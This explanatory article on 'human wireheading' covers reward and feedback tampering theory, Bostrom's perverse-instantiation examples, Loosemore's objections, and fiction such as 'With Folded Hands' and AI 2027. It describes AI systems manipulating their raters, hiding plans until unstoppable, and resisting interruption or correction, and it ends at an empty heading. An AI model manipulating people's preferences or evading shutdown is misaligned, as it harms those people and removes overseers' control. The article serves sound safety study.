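# Human wireheading by advanced AI: how people could be made content and stop wanting control

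## What the scenario says

Human wireheading is a hypothetical outcome of advanced artificial intelligence in which an AI system directly changes people's feelings or preferences so that they are satisfied whatever happens in the world. The people stay alive and may be very happy, but they stop caring whether anyone oversees the system or could switch it off. This makes the scenario a concern for AI safety as well as ethics. The scenario as a whole is conjecture, but some parts of it have more support. Computer scientists have proved results about when a system would gain by influencing people, and researchers have measured the effects of brain stimulation and chatbots on their users.

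### Two senses of "wireheading"

The word "wireheading" comes from science fiction. Larry Niven used it in a 1969 novella about people addicted to an electric current in the brain's pleasure centre. The idea had a real precedent in the 1950s, when James Olds and Peter Milner ran experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains.

AISafety.info, which publishes introductory articles on AI risk, explains wireheading in general by imagining a counter in an agent's head that records how satisfied the agent is. Normally the counter goes up when the agent achieves a goal. In wireheading, something turns the counter up directly while the agent's goals stay unmet.

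Most technical writing uses "wireheading" to describe an AI system that seizes control of its own reward. Even in this sense the word is used loosely, and *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, a short guide for AI researchers, distinguishes several subtly different meanings. A machine that seized its own reward might be harmless, since it might stop doing anything else. But AISafety.info adds that a powerful one could take steps to make sure nobody interrupted it.

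In the second sense, an AI system tries to manipulate the reward signal in a human brain. Alignment Forum's *Wireheading* describes the result as "counterfeit utility", a good feeling without the valued things that normally come with it. Its examples include cocaine and gambling, so human wireheading in this broad sense doesn't require electrodes in the brain. From here on, "human wireheading" means this second sense.

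Both senses can apply at once. If a system's reward depends on what people think of its work, it can increase that reward by changing the people. Explaining how requires a few terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error.

### Reward, and the people who give it

DeepMind (2020) gives the example of a student who is rewarded for good homework and copies a classmate's answers. The student's usual way of doing assignments corresponds to a *policy*, the rule by which a system picks an action in each situation. The mark is the *reward*, a number that training maximizes over time, and the marking scheme is the *reward function*, the rule that turns what happened into that number. The AI safety textbook from the French centre CeSIA describes learning as a loop in which the agent acts, collects rewards and updates its policy to collect more. The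 loop doesn't depend on whether the student understands the material, so it strengthens copying if copying brings higher marks than studying.

A marking scheme is easy to write down for arithmetic homework, but not for an essay, and it is close to impossible for "a helpful answer to a stranger's question". Chatbot developers therefore learn the scheme from people. Suppose the teacher is too busy to mark every essay, so he reads a few hundred pairs and says which essay in each pair is better. An assistant studies those verdicts until she can predict them, and then marks everything else. The assistant corresponds to a *reward model*, a learned stand-in for human judgement, and the whole arrangement is called *training on human feedback*. Any weakness in the teacher's taste passes to the assistant and then to the student. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* mentions such a case, in which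 developers train a language model against a preference model (another name for a reward model) that favours sycophancy, meaning flattery and easy agreement, more than they intended.

When a teacher marks a student's essay, the *reward channel* is everything between the essay and the number in the mark book, including the teacher. The student can cheat in three ways. Copying exploits what the channel measures without changing the channel. This is ordinary *reward hacking*, the broad name for getting high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Altering the mark book interferes with the channel itself, which makes it *reward tampering*. The student could also spend the term charming the teacher or wearing down the teacher's standards until the teacher's verdicts change. Tampering through the person who judges is called *feedback tampering*.

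*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) argues that exploited loopholes call for a better-specified reward, whereas manipulation of the measurement calls for a system designed to keep the agent away from it. A better-specified reward does nothing to stop an agent that can set its own score, and it does little if the people judging an AI have come to like whatever it produces.

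### The chain of four links

A softened teacher is a long way from a pacified population. Getting from the one to the other takes four steps:

1. A system gains from changing people. Altered people would bring it more reward, or less interference, than people as they are.
2. It has a means of doing so, either by direct action on the brain or through conversation, comfort and emotional attachment.
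3. The people become content, or indifferent to who makes the decisions, or so attached to the system that they would object to losing it.
4. The controls still exist, but nobody wants to use them.

The deliberate version of the scenario fails if any one of its steps fails. A system could have strong reasons to change people but no way to do it. People could also be very comfortable and still insist on being able to switch the system off, just as many comfortable people still insist on elections.

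The last link separates human wireheading from the usual account of how people might lose control of AI, in which the system resists being shut down. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper on states' duty to regulate AI, lists the standard fears that a superintelligent system would resist deactivation, disable its own kill switch, or copy itself so widely that no central switch remained. The International AI Safety Report 2026 also treats loss of control as systems escaping their overseers, judging by the summary in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. In these accounts, people want to stop the system but lose the capacity to do so. In human wireheading, the switch still works and somebody has the authority to use it, but people are no longer willing to.

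*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight of present-day systems, lists an overseer's willingness to intervene alongside their authority, skill, grasp of the situation and coordination with colleagues. It asks separately whether an intervention is feasible, given its cost, the effort involved and the time available. An overseer can therefore have permission, training and a working button and still not press it. Willingness in the framework covers an employee's tolerance for risk and sense of responsibility, which is narrower than a society's wish to stay in charge, but the distinction between being willing and being able to intervene applies to both.

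Dependence on an AI system can be hard to distinguish from no longer wanting control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to run essential services afterwards. Its managers will then leave the system running, even if they want control as much as ever. One way to tell the two conditions apart would be to offer the managers a replacement that does the same work just as well and leaves people in charge. Managers who were merely dependent would take it. Those who had stopped wanting control would see no point in switching, and those attached to the system might resent the offer. Such a replacement is seldom available in practice, so the two conditions can look identical from outside for years.

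### Goal, means or drift

The chain can start in more than one place, and where it starts affects how it ends.

Making people content may be the system's *goal*. Someone builds a machine to make people happy, and it finds that acting directly on their brains is the shortest route. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of outcome "perverse instantiation". According to the Alignment Forum, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that a bad design would be expected to produce this result, since exploiting the weak points in how people register value is much easier than giving them what they value. Such a system would have no further plan for people and would keep them content for as long as it ran.

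The system may instead make people content as a means to another goal, such as gaining reward or resources or completing a project, because contented people interfere less. Once people can no longer interfere, the system has no reason to keep them content, or even alive.

The third possibility is *drift*. Firms sell pleasant and useful products, and people who use them lose interest in supervising the machines, though no person or AI system intended this. The first link is then weak, because each seller gains from its own sales but nobody in particular gains from their combined effect. Drift is probably the easiest form to reverse, because no person or system is trying to preserve the result. It may also be the hardest to notice, because nobody planned it.

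Two works of fiction, one of them written as a forecast, illustrate how these forms could play out. A plot can show that a sequence of events makes a coherent story, but not that it is likely.

### "With Folded Hands"

In Jack Williamson's 1947 novelette, published in Astounding Science Fiction, the main character, Underhill, sells clumsy household androids in a small town. A rival shop opens overnight, selling sleek black robots called humanoids. A single brain on a distant planet runs them all, under a Prime Directive to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. One of them tells Underhill, "We exist only to increase the happiness and safety of mankind."

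People accept the humanoids more or less voluntarily. Every home in the city gets one on free trial, and householders can keep the service by signing over all their property to the Humanoid Institute. One of Underhill's salesmen calls to resign because his new humanoid has told him he no longer needs to work. Within a day, humanoids are directing traffic and driving the delivery trucks, and the bank is calling in Underhill's loans.

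The humanoids then become more protective. *Perfect Servants* (Stoddard, 2006) lists what they forbid Underhill's wife to do: cook, because kitchens have sharp tools and hot surfaces; drive in the country; and even read, because novels are about unhappy people in danger. When people find this unbearable, the humanoids resort to brain surgery. Afterward, the patients don't want to resist and don't remember ever wanting to.

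Stoddard compares the story with Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", in which economic planning machines work under much the same rules. Asimov's Machines are also opposed by humans, a society of powerful executives, and respond with small planning errors that make those executives lose money and influence. The executives still object but have less power to act on their objections, whereas Williamson's humanoids set out to stop people from objecting at all.

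The surgery comes late in the story. Underhill's lodger, an old scientist named Sledge, turns out to have invented the humanoids, and the two men try to destroy the central brain with a weapon Sledge designed, but fail. According to Schlock Value's *"With Folded Hands" by Jack Williamson* (2021), the humanoids had known about the plan throughout. They operate on Sledge even though no human can threaten them by then, so the operation hardly protects their rule. Under the Prime Directive, their work is unfinished while a man is miserable. Contentment is the goal here, and people lose the capacity to resist well before the robots take away their willingness, so the story matches the first three links better than the fourth.

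In Writing Atlas's plot summary of *With Folded Hands*, Sledge comes out of hospital cheerful and remembers nothing. The humanoids say a brain tumour had made him imagine he was their creator and try to rebel. Underhill knows this is false, but decides it is safest to pretend to be happy too. Both men say they are content at the end, so asking them how they feel would not reveal that Sledge has been altered and Underhill is pretending out of fear.

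### The race ending of *AI 2027*

In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters, including Lifland and Larsen, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how superhuman AI might arrive. It has two endings. In the "race" ending, a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, a system whose values have diverged from its developer's instructions. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4.

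By December 2027 in the story, Agent-5 advises members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders through video avatars that are better company than any human. Almost everyone with access spends hours a day with it. The prospect of losing it feels like having to work without a laptop and being abandoned by a best friend at the same time. According to a footnote in *AI 2027*, people call the few who refuse to use it luddites or dinosaurs, and rivals who use it outcompete them. People could probably still shut the system down if they tried. For these few months, all four links are in place, and people both depend on the system and are fond of it.

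Later people lose the capacity as well. By 2029 everyone knows that the machines would win any fight, though few would start one. Most people live on a luxurious basic income. The unhappy minority can post angry messages that change nothing or enjoy new forms of "hyper-entertainment", and most choose the entertainment.

The scenario deliberately avoids assuming irresistible persuasion. Agent-5 does ordinary lobbying and office politics, very well, for a conclusion that many important people already hold. Kokotajlo and colleagues are not sure that even a superintelligence could talk a typical person into anything at all, and they think the plot would still work if Agent-5 were no more persuasive than a typical corporate lobbyist. The second link therefore requires much less persuasive skill, but it depends more on the circumstances, which include a rival in China two or three months behind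 and leaders already inclined to continue.

In this scenario, keeping people content is a means to an end. While they are pacified, public trust grows with each quiet week. Then, in mid-2030, Consensus-1, a joint successor to the American and Chinese AI systems, finds that the remaining people are in the way of its factories and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

Yet contentment becomes a goal again on the final page. By 2035 the Earth holds bioengineered creatures that are "to humans what corgis are to wolves". They sit in something like offices, look at readouts all day and excitedly approve of everything, because their approval satisfies some of Agent-4's drives. Agent-4's training had rewarded it for impressing its evaluators, a role now filled by creatures engineered to be impressed.

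In the other, "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, people keep control of an AI system that does what its overseers intend. Even there, humanity could easily drift into a society of superconsumers living in an "opium haze" of luxury and entertainment. Some people want a public debate about alternatives. Others suggest asking the AI, but critics object that it could so easily persuade everyone of its own vision that people would no longer be making the choice. The government mostly leaves people to find their own way. Many give in to consumerism and are happy enough, while others turn to religion or simpler living. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect this future to be very good for most people overall. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group long worried about extinction from AI, doubts that humanity would reach it. Its *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) calls the race ending the only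 realistic path in the scenario and finds the slowdown full of "wildly optimistic miracles".

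## How a goal of making people happy could be met by altering them

A system whose goal is to make people content could wirehead them without being hostile, because altering them would achieve what it was asked to do. The worry is older than computers. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to part of a book by Nick Bostrom, traces it to King Midas and the genies of fairy tales, and names "With Folded Hands" as an early case involving machines. As an argument about AI design, it grew out of a dispute over a magazine column.

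### Hibbard's proposal and Yudkowsky's reply

In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that love people. He distrusted written rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because rules are ambiguous and a super-intelligent machine could search them for loopholes as a lawyer would. He preferred that machines learn their values from people. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire this recognizer, which would now be called a reward model, into more intelligent machines, so that human happiness reinforced whatever the machines had been doing and unhappiness discouraged it.

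Hibbard warned that a machine that maximized average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people, since this would raise the average. He argued that it should instead value each person, as a mother values each of her children, and put its energy where it is needed. This guards against getting rid of unhappy people, but the machine could still alter them to make them happy.

In May 2003, critics on a mailing list described unintended ways to meet Hibbard's goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that "euphoride", an imaginary happiness drug, would satisfy it, as would quintillions of tiny mannequins with the right expressions. Schoon (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, imagined nanoscale "bliss-bots" invading everyone, and remarked that happiness is a signal that someone has achieved a goal rather than a goal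 in itself. If so, a machine built to maximize happiness would be maximizing a signal, and it could do that by turning up the signal directly, which is wireheading.

Hibbard (2003) replied in the same discussion, also under the title *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, that the critics were describing a reflex, not an intelligence. He argued that an intelligent system predicts the long-term effects of its actions. Its model of the world would connect happiness with family, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. As an example, he said that he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

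This reply works against ordinary drugs, which tend to make people miserable in the end, but not against a perfect one. An accurate model of the world would also predict that permanent, reliable contentment is possible, and nothing in the goal would count against using such a drug to produce it.

Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) raises a separate objection about what the recognizer would learn. Photographs of smiles, frowns, cats and boats don't settle whether a molecule-sized smiley face counts as a smile, so a powerful machine trained on them might fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of confusing reinforcement learning in general with one particular kind of neural network. Hibbard also argued that a machine clever enough to take over the galaxy could surely tell a smiley face from a human face.

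*Magical Categories* argues that the goal could go wrong even if the machine's recognizer classified every smile as Hibbard would. The machine would behave well in its "childhood", when it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers. Once it had its own advanced technology, it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies of them.

Hibbard never accepted the objection that an AI rewarded for human smiles might produce smiley faces instead. By 2008 he had changed his proposal from rewarding smiles to rewarding "long-term life satisfaction". In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he admitted that an AI system would maximize its reward by modifying people to be easier to satisfy, which is closer to human wireheading. A better detector can't fix this, because the modified people really are satisfied.

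### Satisfying desires by changing them

Aiming at a feeling may itself be the mistake. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, tested several other goals by imagining a "Golem Genie" that will forever enforce, throughout the universe, whatever moral theory it is given. It is powerful enough to use methods nobody expects, and it follows exact wording without common sense.

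According to one view in neuroscience, pleasure is a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to sensations that are not pleasurable in themselves. A machine told to maximize pleasure could use drugs, surgery or nanotechnology to add this gloss to every sensation, much like plugging everyone into the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine. It could also rebuild people's brains so that one easily supplied experience, such as lying motionless on the ground, felt as pleasurable as possible.

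A machine told to satisfy people's desires could do so by changing what they want. This would work even under Muehlhauser and Helm's strict standard, which counts a desire as satisfied only if the thing desired really happens, so fooling people isn't enough. The machine would have two reasons to change desires. One person's preferences often contradict each other, so no possible world satisfies them all, and different people's desires also conflict, as when two people want to win the same race. If everyone wanted only to lie on the ground, everyone could have what they wanted, and nobody would need to feel any special pleasure.

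### Bostrom's sequence of goals

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) illustrates the problem with a series of failed attempts to fix a machine's instructions, which the philosopher John Danaher summarizes in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. A programmer asks a superintelligent machine to make people smile, perhaps expecting it to tell jokes. The machine paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins. The programmer then forbids it to interfere directly with facial muscles, so the machine stimulates the part of the brain that controls them.

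Banning one method doesn't solve the problem, because the machine still has a reason to use others like it. Programmers can only ban methods they think of, and Danaher notes that human biases and filters keep people from considering the strange ones. A machine may not have these filters, so it may consider methods the programmers missed.

The programmer then changes the goal from making us smile to making us happy. Bostrom supposes that someone has solved the hard problem of defining happiness in code. The goal now covers the feeling itself, but still doesn't specify where the feeling should come from, so the machine implants electrodes in people's pleasure centres. If digital copies of people count as "us", it can meet the goal more fully by copying their minds into a computer and replaying a minute of drugged bliss forever. Giving the machine a conscience doesn't help if its goal is to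 avoid feeling guilty, because it can remove the part of itself that produces guilt.

Testing might not reveal that an AI would alter people to make them happy. Bostrom describes a machine whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While it is weak, it gives helpful answers, makes money and has a delightful personality. When it works out that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would be more reliable, it hides the idea until nobody can stop it. Danaher warns that relying on the possibility of such deception has "significant epistemic costs". If a dangerous system would behave as well as a safe one, good behaviour is not evidence of safety, and it is hard to say what else would count as evidence.

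Bostrom calls all these outcomes "perverse instantiation". Wolf-Brenner (2021), in *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*, calls the concept vague, because people use AI partly to find solutions that they have not thought of and so could not have intended. An unexpected cure for a disease, for example, is not perverse. A natural test is whether the people who set the goal would reject the result once they saw it. For human wireheading, the test has to use their judgement from before the machine altered them, because afterwards they would approve of a result that they would reject today.

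### The argument in five premises

Put together, the cases from Hibbard to Bostrom make the following argument:

1. Designers give a powerful system a final goal that concerns people's state, such as their smiles, happiness or satisfied desires.
2. The goal as specified counts altered people as a success, although the designers would not.
3. Altering people produces more of the desired state, or produces it more reliably, than improving their lives does.
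4. The system does whatever best achieves the goal as specified, even if it knows that the designers meant something else.
5. The system is able to alter people, and nobody can stop it.

The conclusion that the system alters people follows from the five premises, but nobody has proved that all five would hold for a real system, and this would be hard to prove. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) examines a related argument, that badly specified goals lead to human extinction, and asks what a mathematical model would need in order to test it. One requirement is that concepts such as "happy" can't be basic ingredients of the model. If an agent simply has two actions labelled "help" and "harm", the model leaves out the difficulty of saying which is which. Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether badly specified goals would lead to extinction, and they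 suspect that any model meeting all their requirements might be too complicated to analyse.

### Loosemore's objection

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, rejects all such scenarios as incoherent. The nanny is a machine told to maximize human pleasure, and it puts everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Its makers supposedly built it to be benevolent, and it is too intelligent for anyone to stop, yet it concludes that benevolence means forcing people into something they violently oppose. Loosemore writes that most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed to make humanity happy by rewiring everyone to enjoy sitting in bottles, so it is odd to call a machine superintelligent even though it makes the same proposal.

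Loosemore also suggests a safeguard in which a separate part of the program, the "checking code", compares the machine's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had considered this idea too, but worried that a machine told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains instead of improving the code. Loosemore asks why a machine that must consult its programmers before acting would rewire them before consulting them. This is a good reply to Yudkowsky's example, because rewiring the programmers would achieve the goal of maximizing their approval but break a rule to ask them before acting. However, the rule only helps if the machine treats it as binding even when breaking it would better achieve the machine's goal.

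The standard response to Loosemore is that a machine can know what someone meant without being motivated to do it. Bostrom accepts that the machine may understand that nobody wanted electrodes. But its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant, so knowing what they meant is useful mainly for pretending to share their aims. Even some sceptics about AI risk separate intelligence from goals in this way. *Superintelligence 12* quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who doubts that intelligent machines would want to take over the world, because "being smart is not the same as wanting something". By the same reasoning, being smart doesn't make a machine want what its designers wanted.

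Loosemore answers that the objection concerns the machine's consistency, not whether it shares human values. The scenarios assume what Loosemore calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, meaning that once the machine reaches a conclusion, no evidence that its reasoning went wrong can make it reconsider. But an intelligent machine would know that its reasoning is fallible. It has to cut searches short, its probabilities contain errors, and it can't be sure what its more abstract concepts refer to. If its programmers tell it that the dopamine plan results from a design error, the scenario continues only if the machine replies, "I don't care." Loosemore thinks a machine that knew it was fallible but acted as though it were infallible would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to remove it.

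Whether this answer works depends on how precisely the machine's goal is defined. If the goal is precise, such as activity in certain brain regions, the machine can fully allow for errors in its reasoning and still be right that electrodes increase that activity. The programmers' protest shows that they chose the wrong goal, not that the machine made a mistake in pursuing it. Loosemore's point about abstract concepts matters much more if the goal contains a loosely defined word such as "happiness". The machine then has to work out what the word covers, and everyone who uses the word is horrified by the dopamine drip, which is good evidence that the drip doesn't count as happiness.

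Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, develops this second possibility. Even "maximize paperclips" leaves questions open, such as whether something counts as a paperclip if no paper is left for it to clip. Petersen argues that nobody can settle all such questions in advance, so a superintelligent system would have to learn its final goals, partly by reasoning about them. Ethical considerations could enter into that reasoning. Petersen concedes that it is highly controversial whether consistency alone would make a system ethical, since a perfectly consistent tyrant who wanted to maximize suffering seems possible. Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, also disputes Bostrom's view that getting a machine to behave ethically is especially difficult.

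### What language models change

Language models learn what people mean by "happiness" from human writing, so programmers don't have to define it in code. In 2014 it was natural to assume that they would have to. Petersen quotes Bostrom's explanation that programming languages have no built-in term for "happiness", so any definition must eventually come down to mathematical operators and memory addresses. A language model, if asked, can explain why putting electrodes in everyone's brain would not be a good way to "make people happy". Developers also don't give the model a single written goal. They train it on text and then on human judgements and other tasks, and its tendencies emerge from the training.

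A machine's ability to understand ordinary language weakens the premise that a stated goal will leave out what the people who set it meant. It also makes the goal easier to repair by adding conditions. One participant in the *Superintelligence 12* discussion proposed asking for ten paperclips "without killing people" or otherwise stopping the world from going on as usual. The participant argued that if a machine can't understand that condition, there is no reason to think it understands "make ten paperclips". A language model that understands "make people happy" can also understand "without altering them".

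A system that understands what people meant may still act on something else, and Bostrom assumed from the start that his machine would understand. But developers train language models to act on what users mean, and in ordinary use the models mostly do. This is evidence against a future in which AI systems take instructions far too literally. It is weaker evidence about systems powerful enough to alter whole populations, since the machine that pleased its sponsor also behaved well while it was weak.

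Loosemore contrasted machines built around explicit goal statements with "swarm" systems, in which many weak constraints jointly determine behaviour and no single line of code can ruin everything. Language models look more like swarm systems than like the machines in Bostrom's examples. But training that rewards the whole system with a single number can still push all those constraints in one direction.

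Hibbard's 2001 design now seems less dated than Bostrom's written goals, because training on human feedback has the same structure as Hibbard's design and is open to the error he admitted in 2012. That error can occur even if nobody writes "happiness" into the program. The approving creatures at the end of *AI 2027* are a fictional example.

Bostrom's argument requires an AI with a badly chosen goal and a great deal of power, but the AI doesn't have to start with a will to survive. The argument therefore doesn't depend on reading human ambitions into machines, which Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) reasonably warns against. The article argues that tales of AI developing a will to survive, seizing resources and manipulating people reveal more about people than about language models.

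*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* grants that strange or slightly flawed motivations would be dangerous in some kinds of AI system, but argues that developers should aim for systems that follow instructions safely. Such systems could tolerate more error in their motivations, because refusing to go rogue matters more than having perfect long-term aims. By this reasoning, a system wouldn't need a flawless concept of happiness if it reliably refused to alter people. It is fairly easy to specify and test a refusal to implant electrodes, but much harder to specify a refusal to make people gradually easier to please, because ordinary conversation also changes what people want.

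## Reward tampering when the reward comes from a person

A system whose reward depends on a person's judgement can get more reward by changing that person, even if nobody has given it a goal about people's happiness. Researchers developed the theory of reward tampering mainly for systems that interfere with their own software, but much of it also applies to a system that interferes with the person who judges it.

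### Where a system can interfere

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, sort reward tampering by the part of the reward channel that the system interferes with. In *reward-function tampering*, the system changes the rule that turns events into rewards. In *input tampering*, it leaves the rule alone and corrupts the information the rule uses. A self-driving car rewarded for reaching its destination would be tampering with the reward function if it rewrote the program that decides what counts as arriving. It would be tampering with the input if it exploited a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived while standing still.

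Feedback tampering counts as function tampering in this scheme, because a system that influences the judgements behind its reward function changes that function without editing any code.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate function tampering with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. The designers want diamonds in the goal area. The reward at time *t* is

R(t) = D × (diamonds in the goal area) + K × (rocks in the goal area)

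where D and K are each either +1 or −1. The program starts with the wrong values and pays for rocks. A user stands on one square, and if the agent passes over that square, the user corrects both values. On two other squares, the agent can flip the values itself. An agent that maximizes its total reward sets both values to +1 and then collects rocks and diamonds alike.

This counts as tampering in the grid only because the designers assumed that the agent would not walk around the user or step on the squares that change the values. Those two conditions are enough for a grid, but for a human judge, somebody would have to say which influences on a person's opinions are acceptable. A good tutor raises a student's standards, and a good answer often changes the mind of the person who asked, yet neither is tampering. There is no agreed list of such conditions for people, so the line between helping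 people and tampering with them is much less clear than it looks in the theory.

Suppose a household assistant's reward is a rating from 0 to 10 that its owner gives every evening. Hiding dirty dishes in a cupboard would be input tampering, because the owner would apply the same standards to false information. Getting the owner used to a dirty kitchen, or so fond of the assistant that the dirt no longer matters, would be function tampering, because the owner's standards are the reward function. If the manufacturer also uses the ratings to train a reward model for other assistants, lowering the owner's standards would be feedback tampering as well, because the lower standards would spread to those assistants.

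If a robot hides dirty dishes in a cupboard to get a high rating, its owner will be angry on finding them, because deception leaves people's preferences unchanged. If the robot has instead changed the owner's standards, the owner can see the whole kitchen and still give it a 10. Human wireheading is therefore closer to function tampering than to input tampering, and showing people the facts would not undo it.

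Everitt and colleagues apply the same division to human pleasure. They class electrodes in the brain's pleasure centre and pleasure-giving drugs as raising a person's reward directly, and virtual reality as feeding the brain false evidence of interesting surroundings. An assistant that drugged its owner to get better ratings would be tampering with both the owner's reward function and its own.

### Following the arrows

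Everitt and colleagues use *causal influence diagrams* to work out what a system might gain from influencing. The diagrams show what the system can affect and what affects its reward. A square stands for a decision by the system, a diamond for a reward, and a circle for anything else that matters. A solid arrow runs from a cause to its effect. A dotted arrow runs into a decision from each thing the system can observe before making it.

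In a diagram of the household assistant, a square for the day's actions would stand at one end and a diamond for the evening's rating at the other. Two paths of solid arrows would connect them:

- the assistant's actions → the state of the kitchen → the rating
- the assistant's actions → the owner's state of mind → the rating

The manufacturer wants the assistant to earn its rating by cleaning the kitchen. But the owner's mood, standards and fondness for the assistant also affect the rating, and the assistant can affect all three. The owner's state of mind today also affects their state of mind tomorrow, and therefore tomorrow's rating. An owner who has grown fonder of the assistant may give higher ratings for months, much longer than a kitchen stays clean.

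A system has an *instrumental goal* to bring about an event if it can do so and the event would increase its reward. In a diagram, anything the system could have an instrumental goal to influence must lie on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to one of its rewards. The owner's state of mind lies on such a path, in the same position as the values of D and K in the grid. Changing the owner to get a better rating is therefore reward tampering in the ordinary technical sense, provided the manufacturer was counting on the owner's standards to stay independent of the assistant.

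The diagram shows only that this instrumental goal is possible. An arrow means that one thing can affect another, but it doesn't show how strongly or whether the effect is positive or negative, so Everitt and colleagues use diagrams only to rule out instrumental goals. If no path to the reward ran through the owner's mind, the assistant would gain nothing by changing it. Because there is such a path, whether the assistant has this goal depends on numbers that the diagram leaves out, such as how much effort it takes to win over the owner and how much it takes to wash the dishes.

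The assistant's reward could instead depend on what the owner really wanted all along, with the owner's ratings serving only as evidence of that. The assistant would then have a reason to seek informative answers from the owner, but no reason to seek favourable ones. Some proposed training methods aim for this.

The rating can be written as R(s, m), where *s* is the state of the world and *m* is the owner's state of mind. A wireheaded owner has a state of mind for which R(s, m) = 10, the maximum, whatever *s* is. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent has no instrumental goal to tamper with a reward function that already gives the maximum in every state, so the assistant would stop tampering once nothing displeased the owner. But if a relative or a doctor might restore the owner's old standards, the assistant would have a reason to keep them away, because it would lose reward if those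 standards returned.

Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotional state to generate more "likes". If the algorithms do this, and if their intended task is to serve useful content, then they already tamper with their reward. Both conditions are open to dispute, and a diagram can't settle either.

Also unlike the assistant, many AI systems do not learn while in use. Everitt and colleagues model agents that act, collect reward and learn in the same environment. A chatbot that has finished training receives no reward during a conversation, however pleased the user is. Developers may still collect users' ratings and train the next version on them, which could reinforce a habit of softening users. Everitt and colleagues expect many of their results to carry over in some form to systems that gather data and learn in separate phases,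 but they leave the details to further work.

### Where the likeness ends

If a system's reward depends on the approval of a person who is hard to please, changing the person may be the easiest way to get that approval. A system that can write to its own reward register doesn't need anyone to be content, because it can record the highest possible reward even while everyone around it complains.

Even a system of this second sort may be able to get high ratings without influencing people. The owner's rating is stored in the manufacturer's database, and an assistant with access to it could enter a 10 every evening whatever the owner thought. A system that depends on human approval therefore has a motive to change people only while they are easier to influence than the machinery that records their ratings. Engineers can protect a database with passwords and logs, but a rater who talks to the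 system every day is harder to protect. Better computer security could therefore make the rater the easiest part of the process to tamper with.

Changing the recorded number in the database would not help a system that had come to value approval itself rather than the number. Such a system needs somebody to approve of it, and it would gain by making them as easy to impress as possible. The bioengineered creatures at the end of *AI 2027* exist to satisfy a drive of this kind.

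### Why a self-rewarding machine might prevent interruption

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced machine in control of its own reward would be dangerous. In their example, a screen displays how well the world is going as a number between 0 and 1, and a camera reads the number and passes it to an AI system as reward. Everything the system has observed is consistent with its reward tracking either the state of the world or whatever number the camera reads. The system can find out which is right by holding a card marked "1" in front of the camera. If the reward jumps to 1, the system can get more reward by keeping the card in place than by improving the world.

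After that, the main threat to the system's reward is people, who could take away the card, repair the camera or cut the power. Even a small risk of this might matter. If the system gets a reward of 1 at every step, the chance of an interruption is 1 in 1,000 per step, and future rewards count as much as present ones, its expected total is about 1,000. Halving the risk doubles the total to 2,000, and halving it again doubles it to 4,000. So the system always has some use for more protection, and therefore for more resources and for people who don't interfere.

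The conclusion depends heavily on how much weight the system gives to future reward. If each step counts for only 90 per cent as much as the one before, the expected total is about 9.9, and halving the risk of interruption raises it by less than half a per cent. Such a system would have little reason to protect itself if doing so meant giving up any reward.

The argument depends on several other assumptions. The system has to plan ahead and pursue reward, and it must be able to think of the second explanation without a strong built-in preference for the first. It has to lose little by testing the explanations. If the system tries the card while it is still weak, its developers will see this and correct the fault. Interruption also has to reduce its reward, which depends on how its designers treat the period after a shutdown. Finally, the system has to be able to defeat people trying to stop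 it. This last assumption contributes most to turning a malfunction into a catastrophe, and nobody can test it on current systems.

A system protecting its card could pacify people, lock them out or kill them. It would have no reason to prefer pacifying them unless that took fewer resources or was safer. A system that depends on living people's approval can't get rid of all of them, so it is more likely than the first system to produce human wireheading and less likely to cause extinction, at least until it finds a substitute for people.

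A system may also avoid correction without touching its reward channel. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that judges the future by its current reward function and foresees that a different function would change its later behavior. Because it currently gets reward for rocks, it avoids the user, who would make it collect diamonds, and keeps gathering rocks without changing the reward values. People who had lost interest in correcting such an agent would suit its purposes, even though their approval earns it no reward.

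### Experiments on machines

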